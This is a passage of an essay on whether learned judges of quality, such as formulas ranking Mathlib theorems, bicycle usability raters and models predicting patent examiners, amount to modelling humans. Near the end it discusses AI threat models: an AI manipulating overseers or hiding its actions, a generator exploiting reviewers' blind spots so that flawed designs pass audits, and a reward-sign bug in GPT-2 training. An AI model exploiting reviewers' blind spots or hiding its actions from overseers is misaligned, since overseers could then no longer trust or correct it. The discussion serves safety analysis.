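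A success rate of 78 per cent is impressive for fifteen numbers, but they are still a coarse filter. On average, about 22 per cent of the unlisted theorems in a main result's subfield rank above it. If that rate held across the whole library, around 50,000 theorems would rank above an average main result.

### How much it helps to know whose verdict it is

Gangloff also fitted a model in which each group of selectors has its own weights, made up of a shared part and a deviation:

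w(group) = w(shared) + δ(group)

In the rater sense, a judge has a "human model" if it adds the right δ for whichever rater it is predicting, because δ represents that rater. A judge that uses only the shared weights applies the same standard for every rater, so it has no such model.

Dropping the deviations and using only the shared weights lowers the success rate slightly, from 78.3 to 75.8 per cent on main results, from 83.3 to 82.9 on curated lists, and from 83.0 to 82.2 on named results. For main results, the shared weights keep (75.8 − 50) / (78.3 − 50), or 91 per cent, of the improvement over guessing. They keep 99 per cent for curated lists and 98 per cent for named results.

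Giving each subfield of mathematics its own weights made predictions slightly worse, probably because each set of weights was fitted to less data. Individual mathematicians do have their own tastes. Gangloff studied 500 prolific authors, treating the results they stated in their introductions as their selections, and estimated each author's deviation separately from two halves of their papers. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with about 0.01 for halves taken from different authors. But using an author's deviation improved predictions by only 0.8 points.

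So a judge of formal theorems would benefit little from modeling its raters, at least as far as these fifteen features can express their tastes. Two mathematicians might disagree about whether a theorem is beautiful, and if none of the features reflects beauty, the model would treat their disagreement as noise.

The choice of features also limits which rater habits can affect the formula. Gangloff notes that a famous author's results attract names and citations, and that a curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach. No feature records who proved a theorem or when, so fame can influence the weights only through features that correlate with it. If famous mathematicians tended to write deeper proofs, for example, the weight on depth would partly reflect fame.

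### What structure leaves out

Six of the fifteen features come from trained language models, so they aren't purely structural. Four measure how surprising a statement is to such a model, and two measure novelty using similarities computed by a model. Ranking theorems only by how unsurprising they are to a general language model puts listed and named results first about 70 per cent of the time, roughly as often as dependency height does. A statement may be unsurprising to the model because it is simple, or because people have written about it so often. In the second case, a feature that looks like a property of the theorem brings knowledge of the community into the formula.

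The best evidence on structure alone comes from two other formal libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, which different communities built on different logics. Gangloff took five features that need no language model, fitted their weights on Mathlib, and applied those weights unchanged to both libraries. On Metamath's list of 100 famous theorems, the Mathlib weights ordered 76.9 per cent of pairs correctly, against 77.8 per cent for weights fitted on Metamath. On HOL Light's results named after a person, they ordered 74.9 per cent correctly, against 71.5 per cent for weights fitted on HOL Light. This is as close as anyone has come to the alien-replacement test for theorems, though all three communities consist of human mathematicians who learned much the same famous theorems.

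Metamath also names elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and the borrowed weights did worse than guessing on results with such names, at 41.6 per cent. People evidently name theorems for different reasons, some of them unrelated to depth.

Structure also predicts much less when nobody has written it down. Gangloff tried to predict which results from 20,144 ordinary papers would appear in the papers' introductions. Predictions were correct 52.9 per cent of the time using features of the statement, 62.6 per cent using features of the proof, and 66.9 per cent using the language model. The comparison was harder than in Mathlib because the alternatives were other theorems from the same paper, but informal proofs also leave most of their dependencies unstated.

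Gangloff attributes the language model's lead on curated lists to its knowledge of the canon, meaning the results that people teach, survey and treat as landmarks. On this view, the extra knowledge is about the community, and no description of a theorem could contain it. That is plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that some of the lead comes from understanding the mathematics. The language model can read a theorem's statement, whereas the fifteen features record only its size and shape.

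The formula did worst at choosing between versions of the same theorem. Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalizations and trivial variants of 1,467 theorems, then kept those that a prover could prove. A formula fitted for this task picked the real theorem in 62 per cent of groups after the trivial variants were removed, against 26 per cent for guessing. Most of that success came from the text before the theorem in its file, which the author wrote to lead up to it. Without that text, and with the trivial variants included, the formula picked the real theorem in 33 per cent of groups, against 21 per cent for guessing.

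Even that small advantage disappeared when Gangloff left special cases out of the training data and removed the features that revealed how the variants had been made. The formula then ranked the special case above the real theorem 84 per cent of the time. Mathlib's reviewers make this kind of decision whenever they ask for a more general lemma. A domain-restricted AI using this formula could find the right area of mathematics but produce badly chosen versions of good theorems.

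### Compression as a measure of worth

Gangloff's weights come from human selections, even if the finished formula contains nothing about the people who made them. The leading candidate for a measure that uses neither human selections nor information about people is compression, meaning how much shorter mathematics becomes when a result or definition is available.

A lemma that takes 10 lines to state and prove, and shortens 20 other proofs by 4 lines each, makes the library 20 × 4 − 10 = 70 lines shorter, whoever reads it. A lemma of the same length that shortens only two proofs by 4 lines each makes the library 2 lines longer.

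It is hard to know how long the other proofs would have been without the theorem. Gangloff's version of the measure assumes that every proof using a theorem would otherwise have to contain the theorem's whole proof. If the 10 lines consist of a 2-line statement and an 8-line proof, 20 copies of the proof take 160 lines, and the saving is 150 lines instead of 70. This assumption tends to overstate the saving, because mathematicians can often find a shorter way around a missing theorem. A more accurate figure would require searching for the best proof without the theorem, and would depend on how good the search was.

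Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, argue that compressibility distinguishes the mathematics people value from the mass of valid deductions. Their simplest example is the way we write numbers. Writing 999,999 as tally marks takes 999,999 symbols. With abbreviations for ten, a hundred and so on up to a hundred thousand, it takes 54, nine for each of the six places. So few abbreviations can shorten it this much because only the number of tallies matters. Order also matters in a string of zeros and ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such strings of length one hundred, and Aksenov and colleagues prove that a modest stock of abbreviations can't shorten all of them by more than a constant factor.

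They then tested which of these two cases Mathlib resembles. They compared each item's length as written with its length after replacing every definition and lemma by its full contents, down to primitive symbols. The typical written length stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens at every depth. The expanded length roughly doubled with each level of depth, and the longest item expanded to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. This fits the model based on numbers but not the one based on strings, so they conclude that human mathematics occupies a thin, highly compressible part of formal mathematics. An AI looking for worthwhile results could try to stay in that part.

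The evidence for this is suggestive. Mathlib's contributors like short proofs and split long ones into lemmas, so the steady written length may partly reflect these habits. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that contributors' choices and Lean's design shape the library's structure. Applying the same measurements to a large set of valid theorems that nobody had selected would help show whether compressibility distinguishes human mathematics.

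They propose to measure interest partly by how much proof lies behind a short statement. They also suggest a refinement based on PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. In Gangloff's version for theorems, each result repeatedly divides most of its score equally among the results it uses. A lemma therefore ranks highly if many results use it, especially if those results also rank highly. Gangloff lists *Connected theorems* (Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) as an example of work that builds similar graphs from ordinary papers.

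Dependency height, which closely tracks a theorem's expanded length, predicts fairly well on its own which theorems people select. The usage features, which include PageRank and the number of lines saved, predict this poorly, and adding them to the other features made almost no difference. Mathematicians seem to single out theorems that build on a lot of other mathematics more than theorems that save work elsewhere.

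For definitions, usage matters more. Gangloff tried to predict which definitions Mathlib's files list as their main ones. Predictions based on usage were right 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60.9 per cent for those based on features available at the start and 54.9 per cent for the language model's. A definition's form didn't predict how much people later used it, so an AI would have to try out a new definition before judging it.

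The number of lines a lemma saves can still be a good measure of its usefulness, even though it matches human interest poorly. Gangloff notes that many papers may cite a technical lemma because their proofs need it, even though nobody finds it interesting. The lemma that saves 70 lines may be like this. If the builders want an AI that makes further mathematics easier, they may prefer that lemma to a celebrated theorem that nothing else depends on.

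### When people chose the library

The 70-line saving still depends on human judgment, because Mathlib contains those 20 proofs only because people thought the theorems were worth proving. If contributors had formalized only two of them, adding the same lemma would have made the library 2 lines longer. Compression on a human library therefore measures how useful a result is for proving the things people chose to prove.

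The objection is correct, but it shows only that the measure models humans in the information sense, the weakest of the five. The rules of chess also model humans in that sense. Nothing in the calculation represents a mathematician. The dependence on people may even be welcome, since it ties the measure to mathematics that somebody wanted.

To remove this dependence, builders can compute the measure on a machine-generated theory. Programs of this kind date from the 1970s, when Douglas Lenat's AM explored elementary set theory and number theory using 243 hand-written heuristics. According to Gangloff, it rated a concept by criteria such as how many examples it had and whether it was linked to concepts already rated as interesting, and it rediscovered the prime numbers this way. Simon Colton's HR, from around 2000, built new concepts from old ones and scored them with simple formulas. One,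 comprehensibility, is 1 divided by the number of steps used to build the concept. Another, applicability, is the share of known cases that are examples of the concept, so "is prime" scores 0.4 on the numbers from 1 to 10. These programs didn't learn from anyone's verdicts, though Lenat and Colton put their own ideas of what is interesting into the rules.

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-written rules with rules found by search. Their system, FERMAT, starts from a few concepts, such as zero, equality and the successor function (which adds one). It has nine ways to make new definitions and four to make conjectures, and it sends the conjectures to an automatic prover. Repeating the successor function gives addition, and repeating addition gives multiplication. Divisibility can then be defined by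 whether some number times x equals y.

The possibilities multiply quickly, so FERMAT needs a scoring program to decide what to develop next. A second system, EvoAbstract, produces the scoring programs as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the best scoring programs so far and writes a new one in Python. The program can use facts about the growing theory, such as how many steps it took to build a concept or how many others depend on it.
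2. FERMAT explores mathematics for a fixed time, guided by the new program.
3. The program's grade is the average number of items that FERMAT finds from a fixed list.
4. Every eight rounds, the language model picks out useful pieces of the best programs and saves them for reuse.

The list for number theory contains 180 concepts, theorems and conjectures. The list for the finite field with 27 elements, a small number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, contains 67. The table gives the average number of listed items found per run. FunSearch is the same method without the step that saves useful pieces.

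| Scoring rule | From zero and successor (of 180) | From basic arithmetic (of 180) | Finite field (of 67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote without feedback, average | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The evolved programs clearly beat the hand-written formulas, especially when starting from basic arithmetic, where they found almost three times as many items as comprehensibility did. Saving useful pieces made little difference to the final scores. Starting from zero and successor, the system reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. Starting from basic arithmetic, it also reached powers and prime numbers. It still found only a small part of the list and had trouble with the conjectures.

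Human valuation decided the grades, so these results don't show that a machine can recognise worthwhile mathematics without it. Tsoukalas and colleagues took the number theory items from an introductory textbook and a small set of famous conjectures, so a program did well if it led FERMAT to things that people had already found worth writing about. A program that led to an equally good concept missing from the list would have received no credit for it. They also used the same list to guide the search and to measure its success, so it is unclear how well the programs would do on concepts they hadn't evolved to find.

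A program may receive little human information this way. A run produces about 128 programs, and picking one of them conveys only seven bits. More can get through, because the grades also influence what the language model writes next, and the language model already contains information about mathematicians' tastes. But the finished program is a page or two of readable code that adds up scores for things like depth and connections. It takes no human verdicts as input when it runs, and like Gangloff's shared weights, it has fixed scoring criteria and no variable that represents anyone's opinion.

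FERMAT also shows that a machine can fill its own theory with junk when worth is measured on that theory. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that one of GPT-4o's programs rewarded complexity and connections, both of which grow as the theory does, so FERMAT kept building more convoluted objects. Even the best evolved programs could overrate equality, which led to many redundant or empty statements.

Compression has the same weakness. Suppose a generator proves a thousand trivial theorems, and a 10-line lemma shortens each proof by one line. The lemma saves a net 990 lines, compared with 70 for the lemma in the earlier example. PageRank doesn't solve this, because the trivial theorems start with the same share of the score as any other. Mathlib's maintainers keep such theorems out, so the selection that made the measure depend on people also prevents trivial theorems from distorting it.

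One can at least test a human-free measure without a list of famous concepts. Gangloff mentions that Patel and colleagues (2026) checked the ratio of proof length to statement length against how much a theorem compresses the rest of its library. On a machine-built library, a test like this would need no human verdicts. The test could show that one measure predicts the other, but the builders would still have to decide that they want compression, and which theorems it should count.

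## What is learned from design reviews and patent records

A program can compute how deep a theorem is, or how much proof it saves, without referring to people. Engineers have many similar measures, such as weight and strength. But they also ask whether a product is comfortable or easy to repair, and patent examiners ask whether an invention is obvious. Nobody can fully explain what these criteria mean without mentioning people, so predicting people's verdicts based on them might amount to modelling humans, whatever data the judge learns from.

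### Criteria that mention people

"Usable", "attractive", "maintainable" and "obvious" are all defined by reference to people. A tool is usable if its users can work it, and an idea is obvious if a suitably skilled person would have thought of it. Mass, drag and failure load are defined without reference to anyone, so an alien engineer with the same instruments would get the same readings.

Design reviews mix the two groups. Suppose a panel reviews a new brake lever for a bicycle and makes these comments, which are invented:

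| Comment | Criterion | Mentions people by definition? |
|---|---|---|
| It weighs 92 grams | Mass | No |
| It snaps under a load of 600 newtons | Failure load | No |
| The pivot wears out after 80,000 pulls | Wear | No |
| A rider with small hands can't reach it | Usability | Yes |
| A mechanic has to take off the grip to change the cable | Maintainability | Yes |
| It looks cheap | Attractiveness | Yes |
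| Anyone would have thought of that adjusting screw | Obviousness | Yes |

Many real comments belong to both groups. "Too heavy" compares a mass with a limit set by what riders will put up with. "Strong enough" compares the failure load with how hard a frightened rider squeezes. But once somebody has set the limits, an AI can use them as plain numbers.

The comments about people also require very different kinds of knowledge. Whether small hands can reach the lever depends on finger length, which you can measure, but whether it looks cheap depends on what buyers have come to associate with cheapness.

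The same raters often judge both kinds of criteria. In *How Generative AI supports human in conceptual design* (2025), five professional designers scored forty designs from 1 to 7 on five criteria, including usability (whether potential users could easily achieve their goals with the product) and feasibility (whether anyone could realistically build it). Developers could train an AI judge on the feasibility scores alone. If the designers had given only an overall score, the judge would have to learn the criteria together.

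Even design criteria that don't mention people can need facts about people to be useful. *FRAMED* (2022) describes a dataset of simulated bicycle frames with their weights and safety factors (the strength of the material divided by the greatest stress on it). The lightest valid frame weighs 1.6 kilograms and has safety factors above 2.4 in two of the tests, but it is so compact that it may have been meant for children. *FRAMED* warns that an optimiser could keep improving its score by shrinking a frame towards zero. Someone therefore has to specify the size of adults to get a bicycle that fits them.

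Drag is similar. Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BikeBench*, a set of tests for AI systems that design bicycles, that the rider's body usually causes much more drag than the bicycle does. They trained their drag predictor on 4,000 airflow simulations, which describe the rider by six body measurements. Those measurements represent a person, so they count as a human model on the broadest definition, but they include nothing about the rider's beliefs or tastes. Yudkowsky's ban covers models of minds, so it would presumably allow this model of a body.

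### Learning from ratings of bicycles

BikeBench also includes a model trained on human opinion. Regenwetter and colleagues chose 200 bicycles and asked raters from 14 countries where cycling is common, "Does this bicycle look easy to use?" They collected 10,350 valid yes-or-no answers, about 50 for each bicycle, and trained the model to predict the share of raters who would say yes. At least 70 per cent of a bicycle's raters said yes for 49 of the bicycles and no for another 51. Neither answer reached 70 per cent for the remaining 100.

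Chiotti (2025), in *Guiding the Latent Space of Generative Models based on Subjective Human Factors*, used crowdsourced bicycle ratings to train a classifier for usability. It classified 95 per cent of the test bicycles correctly. Its answers depended almost entirely on three measurements: the saddle height, the height of the front of the frame, and a field labelled "CS", which is probably the length of the tubes running back to the rear wheel. The 95 per cent figure may overstate its accuracy on bicycles in general. If Chiotti used only bicycles with a clear verdict, as BikeBench's own classification data does, the classifier was neither trained nor tested on the half that raters disagreed about.

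So usability is defined in terms of people, but a system can judge it using little more than a rule about three lengths. Like the colour meter described earlier, such a system carries information about people, since creatures with longer legs would want higher saddles, but it isn't a human model in the rater sense.

A fixed rule stops working when users differ. The right saddle height for a tall adult is wrong for a child, so a judge of both designs needs the rider's size as an input. BikeBench calculates fit without asking anyone's opinion. Its program uses the rider's measurements and the type of cycling to work out the largest angles that the knee, hip and shoulder reach, and compares them with published targets.

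The ratings may also reflect something other than ease of use, since raters were asked about how a bicycle looks. Someone who has only ridden ordinary bicycles might reject an unusual one that is easy to ride. Comparing the ratings with the calculated joint angles would show how often the two disagree, though some of the disagreement would come from aspects of usability that joint angles don't measure.

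Joint angles can't determine whether something is attractive or exciting, and differences between raters matter more for these judgments. In a workshop described in *Inspired by AI?* (2024), car designers rated six AI-generated wheels for novelty and usefulness. Their sense of novelty was closely related to surprise, which depended on each designer's experience and expectations. They considered two wheels novel but not useful, and they were willing to give up some usefulness for novelty because they were confident they could make a design work later. A judge predicting ratings like these for several designers would do better if it represented what each had seen before.

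A model may also learn to judge how designs look without being able to use that judgment when making them. *AUV-Bench* (2026), which tests models on the look of screen designs, reports that current models are partly competent at aesthetic judgment but don't apply it consistently when they repair or create designs. A model's judgments of attractiveness may therefore be a poor guide to what a generator built from the same model will produce.

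### Choosing drones by numbers and by looks

Engineers can sometimes replace opinions with simulated or measured performance. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, judged people's choices of drone designs against simulated performance. They recruited 156 students at an American university, 29 of them drone hobbyists and 127 from an engineering design course. The students picked the drone they thought best for three jobs, such as monitoring wildfires, from sets of 2, 8 and 16 AI-generated designs. For each job, they chose once using 3D pictures, once using simulated performance figures, and once using both.

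The entropies that Xu and colleagues report for the two-drone problem imply that about 97 per cent of students picked the better drone from the numbers alone, 65 per cent from the numbers and pictures together, and 11 per cent from the pictures alone. The better drone looked odd, which put people off. In the problem with 16 drones, 21 of the 38 students who had picked one unusual design from its numbers switched to a particular conventional design when the pictures were added. One student said that a design had "the best statistics" but didn't believe it would work in real life.

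The standard partly determined the result. Xu and colleagues identified the best drone with a formula that gave equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost. Students who saw the numbers had these quantities or could work them out, and had no pictures to distract them.

The formula also omitted things that mattered. The wildfire brief asked for a drone that flies steadily in cross-winds, but Xu and colleagues list cross-wind performance among the things their simulator may not capture. They accept that the pictures may have given students real information about such things. Several students said they preferred symmetrical drones, expecting them to be easier to maintain or manufacture.

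A judge trained on the students' choices from pictures would very likely learn to prefer symmetry. The choices alone can't show whether that preference is a habit of the raters or a sensible rule about maintenance. Someone could find out by building symmetric and asymmetric drones and timing the repairs.

### What a patent grant certifies

Detailed ratings of designs are scarce, but patent offices have recorded their decisions on inventions for generations. A patent applicant submits claims, each defining something the patent would cover. A claim must be new and not obvious, and the invention must be useful in a legal sense. Patents have other requirements, such as a clear description, but these three come closest to judgments of quality.

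Whether a claim is novel depends on what is already public, which in practice mostly means documents. Suppose the company behind the brake lever claims a carbon-fibre lever with a screw for adjusting its reach. One earlier patent shows an aluminium lever with such a screw, and another shows a carbon-fibre lever without one. The claim is new because neither document contains both features.

Section 103 of the US patent statute (govinfo, *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*) bars a patent on an invention that would have been obvious, before the filing date, to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". The US patent office's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) describe this person as hypothetical. To decide how skilled this person is, examiners may consider the problems in the field and their earlier solutions, how fast the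 field changes, how sophisticated its technology is, and how educated its workers are.

Article 56 of the European Patent Convention sets a very similar test, called inventive step. According to the European Patent Office's *Inventive step*, this test applies only after an invention has been found novel. The European Patent Office's *Person skilled in the art* describes an imaginary practitioner with average knowledge and ability, access to everything public, and the means to do routine experiments. This practitioner is sometimes a research team.

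The carbon-fibre lever would probably fail this test if an ordinary lever designer would have expected the screw to work as well in carbon fibre. If everyone in the trade knew that carbon fibre cracks around screws, an applicant who had found a way to prevent the cracks might succeed.

An examiner's verdict on obviousness is one person's estimate of what an imaginary person would have thought at an earlier date. The examiner already knows the solution, which can make it seem easier to find than it was. An AI trained on these verdicts would learn any hindsight bias in them along with the law.

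Treating obviousness as a search problem would still require knowing what practitioners can do, which changes as they learn. A program would start from the documents available on the filing date, apply routine modifications, and call an invention obvious if those modifications led to it within a certain number of steps. Both the modifications and the number of steps would have to match practitioners' abilities. The legal definition seems to invite such a search, since a person with access to everything ever published resembles a database more than an engineer, but the US Supreme Court has held that the skilled person has ordinary creativity and is "not an automaton". It has also held that market demand can drive a design change that no publication suggests.

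A system that judges obviousness therefore needs an internal representation of what practitioners know and can do. This is very close to a model in the rater sense, except that it represents practitioners instead of the examiners who gave the verdicts. It could be quite crude, perhaps a skill level for each field and decade, and Yudkowsky's whitelist might allow that.

The usefulness requirement is much easier to meet. Section 101 of the US statute requires an invention to be useful, and Article 57 of the European Patent Convention requires only that some kind of industry, including agriculture, could make or use it. A brake lever that stops a bicycle meets both requirements, even if every lever in the shops works better. A patent grant is therefore weak evidence that an invention is worth having. An invention's worth can still affect the decision indirectly, because US examiners may treat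 commercial success, a long-felt need or other people's failures as evidence that the invention wasn't obvious.

### Models that predict examiners' verdicts

In *PANORAMA*, Lim, Nam and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can reproduce the steps of a patent examination. They collected 8,143 US applications from 2015 to 2024, with the examiners' letters and the patents cited in them, and made three tasks. In the first, a model sees a claim and eight earlier documents and must pick the ones the examiner cited against it. In the second, it picks the relevant paragraph from five. In the third, it sees the claim with the cited documents and paragraphs and must say whether the examiner rejected the claim as not new, rejected it as obvious, or allowed it.

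| Task | Random answers | Best model without extra training | Best model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the documents | 5.6 | 77.3 | 82.9 |
| Finding the paragraph | 27.1 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Predicting the verdict | 32.3 | 45.4 | 51.7 |

The models were much better at matching texts than at predicting verdicts. Most scored below chance on the verdicts or only slightly above it, and several gave the same answer nearly every time. Three small models trained on the examiners' verdicts scored between 48 and 52.

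We would expect this result if obviousness depends on a point of view that the documents don't supply, but there are other explanations. The verdict task mixes novelty with obviousness, so a low score could come from either. Some of the recorded verdicts are also wrong, because Lim and colleagues used a language model to extract them from the letters. Patent professionals checked 1,874 claims and flagged 132 (7 per cent) for having the wrong legal ground, and the legal ground is what the models had to predict. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

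The improvement from training is also hard to interpret. For claims that the examiner had allowed, Lim and colleagues supplied a paragraph that the examiner had cited against a different claim. A model could therefore improve by learning that a badly matching paragraph means "allowed", a pattern created by the test that would teach it nothing about inventions or examiners.

Researchers could test whether a model represents the skilled person by keeping the claims and documents the same and changing only the description of the people in the field, for example from technicians with two years' training to engineers with doctorates. A model that represents the skilled person should classify more claims as obvious in the second case, while one that only compares texts should give the same answers in both.

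Later work has made the tasks more realistic. *Novel or Not?* (2026) criticizes PANORAMA for having models choose from a small, fixed set of documents, whereas real examiners have to search enormous collections. *PatRe* (2026) uses 480 recent examination records and has models write both the examiner's letters and the applicant's replies. The replies matter for the restriction because applicants write them to change an examiner's mind. A model trained to write successful replies would be learning to choose words for their effect on a person, which is the influence sense, even if the subject is a mechanical part such as a brake lever.

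Models that judge novelty also learn from examiners. According to *PEDANTIC* (2025), the datasets for this task take their positive examples from documents that an examiner marked as destroying a claim's novelty. A model trained on them could pick up the examiners' reading habits. But anyone can check a novelty verdict by reading the claim alongside the document. Obviousness is harder to check because it depends on the judgment of a hypothetical skilled person, whom nobody can consult.

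### Whose valuation each patent signal records

Patent records contain several other signs of value, and each reflects a different group's judgment:

| Signal | Who decides | What it mainly records |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Examiner | The claims meet the legal tests |
| Examiner's citation | Examiner | An earlier document bears on those tests |
| Applicant's citation | Applicant and lawyers | They knew of a document and chose, or had, to disclose it |
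| Renewal payment | Owner | Keeping the patent seems worth the fee |
| Share-price reaction | Investors | The patent should increase the company's profits |

Unlike a researcher's citation, a patent examiner's citation is seldom praise for either the earlier or the later invention. It often means that someone had already invented what the applicant claims. Higham, Kotula and colleagues (2026) extracted about 850,000 citations from US examiners' letters to complement the lists printed on the front pages of patents.

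US patent applicants must disclose any relevant documents they know about, and this duty of candour gives them a reason to cite too much. Rose, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning*, tested the hypothesis that US patents cite less closely related papers than patents in other large jurisdictions do, and proposed the duty of candour as the reason. An AI judge that treated every citation as praise would be learning partly from citations that lawyers included out of caution.

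An owner who pays $4,000 to renew a patent presumably expects to gain at least that much from it, but the payment doesn't show whether the patent is worth $5,000 or $5 million. The patent may also be valuable only because it blocks a competitor, which benefits no one but the owner.

The share-price method puts a dollar figure on each patent. *The anatomy of Green AI technologies* (2025) uses estimates made in this way. The value of a patent is

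ξ = M × E[v | R] / (N × (1 − π))

M is the company's market value on the day before the grant, R is the unusual part of its share-price movement around the grant day, and E[v | R] is the estimated portion of R due to the patent. N is the number of patents the company received on the grant day, and π is the average chance that an application succeeds, about 0.56.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion receives one patent, and the method attributes a 0.044 per cent rise in the company's value, or $4.4 million, to it. Investors already thought the patent had a 56 per cent chance of being granted, so the share price included 56 per cent of its value. The $4.4 million is the remaining 44 per cent, and the whole patent is worth $10 million. If the company had received two patents that day, the formula would value each at $5 million, however different they were.

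To calculate E[v | R], the patent's expected value given R, the method assumes that R is the patent's value plus noise, and that each has a distribution of a particular shape. Dividing a verdict into quality and habit presents the same difficulty, since it also requires assumptions about each part.

*ERA-IT* (2025), a proposal for valuing newly filed patents with a language model, cites a study by Svensson which found that renewals, later citations, and the number of related patents filed elsewhere measure different aspects of a patent's value. Someone who trains a judge on one of these signals is also choosing whose interests the judge will serve.

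The wording of an application can also predict its success. *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation* (2026) found that applications with a larger share of promotional words did worse at the patent office, after controlling for readability and a measure of novelty. The pattern almost disappeared in chemistry and reversed in electrical technology. Applicants with weak inventions may boast more, which could produce the overall pattern even if examiners don't dislike boasting. Either way, a judge that read whole applications could become more accurate by learning how promotional language relates to success in each field, without learning anything about the inventions.

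### Which criteria require a model of people

The premise that predicting verdicts is modelling humans holds most strongly for obviousness, because the criterion itself refers to what a skilled person would find obvious. If two fields had equally detailed publications but differently skilled workers, the same step could be obvious in only one of them. A judge that is accurate across fields and decades has to represent that difference somehow, and cleaner training data wouldn't remove the need. Fortunately, builders can usually do without this criterion, since a brake lever works equally well whether or not an ordinary engineer would have thought of it.

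The meanings of "usable", "attractive" and "maintainable" guarantee only that an accurate judge of them carries information about humans that physics alone doesn't supply. That is enough for the premise to hold in the information sense, even with Hobson's amendment. Whether the judge also represents people depends on the data. If the verdicts all concern one kind of user, a few fixed lengths may be enough. If users vary, the judge needs a variable for them. For a brake lever, that variable might be as harmless as hand size, but for anything that sells on its looks, it would have to describe people's tastes. The market value of a patent also refers to people by definition, since it depends on what buyers will pay.

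Judging mass, drag or failure load doesn't inherently require a model of humans. An AI that learns failure loads from levers that engineers have broken in a test rig isn't predicting human verdicts, so the premise doesn't apply. If it learns from reviewers' opinions about which levers look strong, it may learn that reviewers distrust unfamiliar shapes. Novelty in patent law is similar to these properties because it is judged by comparing texts, but almost all the available labels come from examiners.

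## Which dangers of human models a learned judge of quality carries

A judge can model people in one or more of the five senses and still be harmless. Whether the restriction should cover it depends on the reasons for the restriction. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives five main ones: simulated people who might suffer, unplanned parts with goals of their own, manipulation, malfunctions and the loss of independent audits. These dangers require very different amounts of modelling. Simulating someone who can suffer takes something close to a whole mind, but a judge can make an audit less independent just by making the same mistakes as the auditors.

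### Simulated people and unexpected agents

The worry about simulated people, Bostrom's "mind crime", is that an accurate model of a person may share whatever makes people matter morally. Nobody knows for certain what that is, but a formula with fifteen weights or a rule about three lengths on a bicycle almost certainly lacks it. To raise this worry, a judge would have to be at least a human model in the psychology sense, and probably a good deal more. It would come closest if it reconstructed its raters' thinking step by step, but valuation records seldom contain enough detail to train it to do so. A language model that writes out what a conference's reviewers would value is somewhat closer than the formula or the bicycle rule, but it got most of that ability from pretraining.

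Shah gave mind crime little weight for another reason. He expects people to stop such simulations fairly quickly if AI turns out to do what people want, and he was comparing the harm with the whole long-term future. Someone who doesn't make that comparison will find his argument less reassuring.

Unexpected agents could arise because people plan. According to Kumar and Garrabrant, predicting someone who reasons towards a goal can turn into a search over possible reasoners, and the search may settle on one with its own goals. This danger also requires a human model in the psychology sense. A judge that predicts which of two papers will be cited more has little human planning to predict. Patent applicants' replies to examiners are more worrying because each reply is a move in a negotiation. Kumar and Garrabrant thought human modelling made unexpected agents only slightly more likely, and Shah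 wasn't convinced that predicting preferences made them more likely at all.

### Manipulation and malfunction

Manipulation requires a model of humans in the influence sense, because the system has to choose its outputs for their effect on people. To manipulate people well outside a narrow domain, it also needs a model in the psychology sense. Kumar and Garrabrant have in mind an AI that hacks into supposedly secure systems or hides what it is doing, and a good psychological model would help it predict what its overseers will overlook. A judge of brake levers that has learned the size of riders' hands would not help with that. If the judge's score is used as a reward, the generator does search for levers that please reviewers, but this is very different from deceiving a security team.

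Kumar and Garrabrant reply that modelling people is close to manipulating them "in design space", so a small error in building a system meant to model people could produce one that manipulates them. This is plausible for a general language model, which can already flatter and mislead, but much less plausible for a short list of weights. If the judge is built on a language model, most of the danger was there before training on valuation records began, and leaving the records out wouldn't remove it.

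Malfunctions include simple programming errors. An AI that has a detailed record of what people like also has a record of what they hate, and one reversed sign can make it treat what they hate as what they like. This happened at OpenAI while it was training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, and the same bug reversed a second term, which kept the text fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and discovered the error only when training had finished.

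A theorem judge with its sign reversed would reward tedious theorems and waste computing time. A judge trained on safety reviews of drugs would, if reversed, reward poisons. But so would a reversed model trained only on laboratory measurements of toxicity, so the harm comes from the subject matter and not from any representation of the reviewers. A model of humans in the prediction sense is enough for this danger, but it isn't always necessary.

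Kumar and Garrabrant also mention that if an AI cares about what people value, someone could extort concessions from it by threatening those things. A learned judge of bracket quality gives an extortionist very little to threaten. Shah answered that such threats only work on an AI that shares our values, and that he would still much rather have one.

### What a reviewer's approval is worth

The argument about independent audits applies far more directly to judges. In Kumar and Garrabrant's example, an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its builders first test it on invented cities, some outlandish, and it returns sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments and figures. A plan that looks good probably is good if the AI knows about transit and nothing about people. But an AI that also knows what people approve of may have made the plan look good by fitting it to the people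 checking it.

Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and reviewers pass 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, they pass 45 good and 5 bad, so a passed design is good 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose a judge with the reviewers' blind spots steers the generator. Half of the designs are still good, but 60 per cent of the bad ones now pass. The reviewers pass 45 good designs and 30 bad ones, so a passed design is good only 60 per cent of the time. Because they pass 75 designs instead of 50, the AI seems to them to have improved.

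This example assumes that the judge changes the bad designs without adding any good ones. The result is different under other assumptions:

| Use of the judge | Good designs per 100 reviewed | Good designs passed | Bad designs passed | Passed designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
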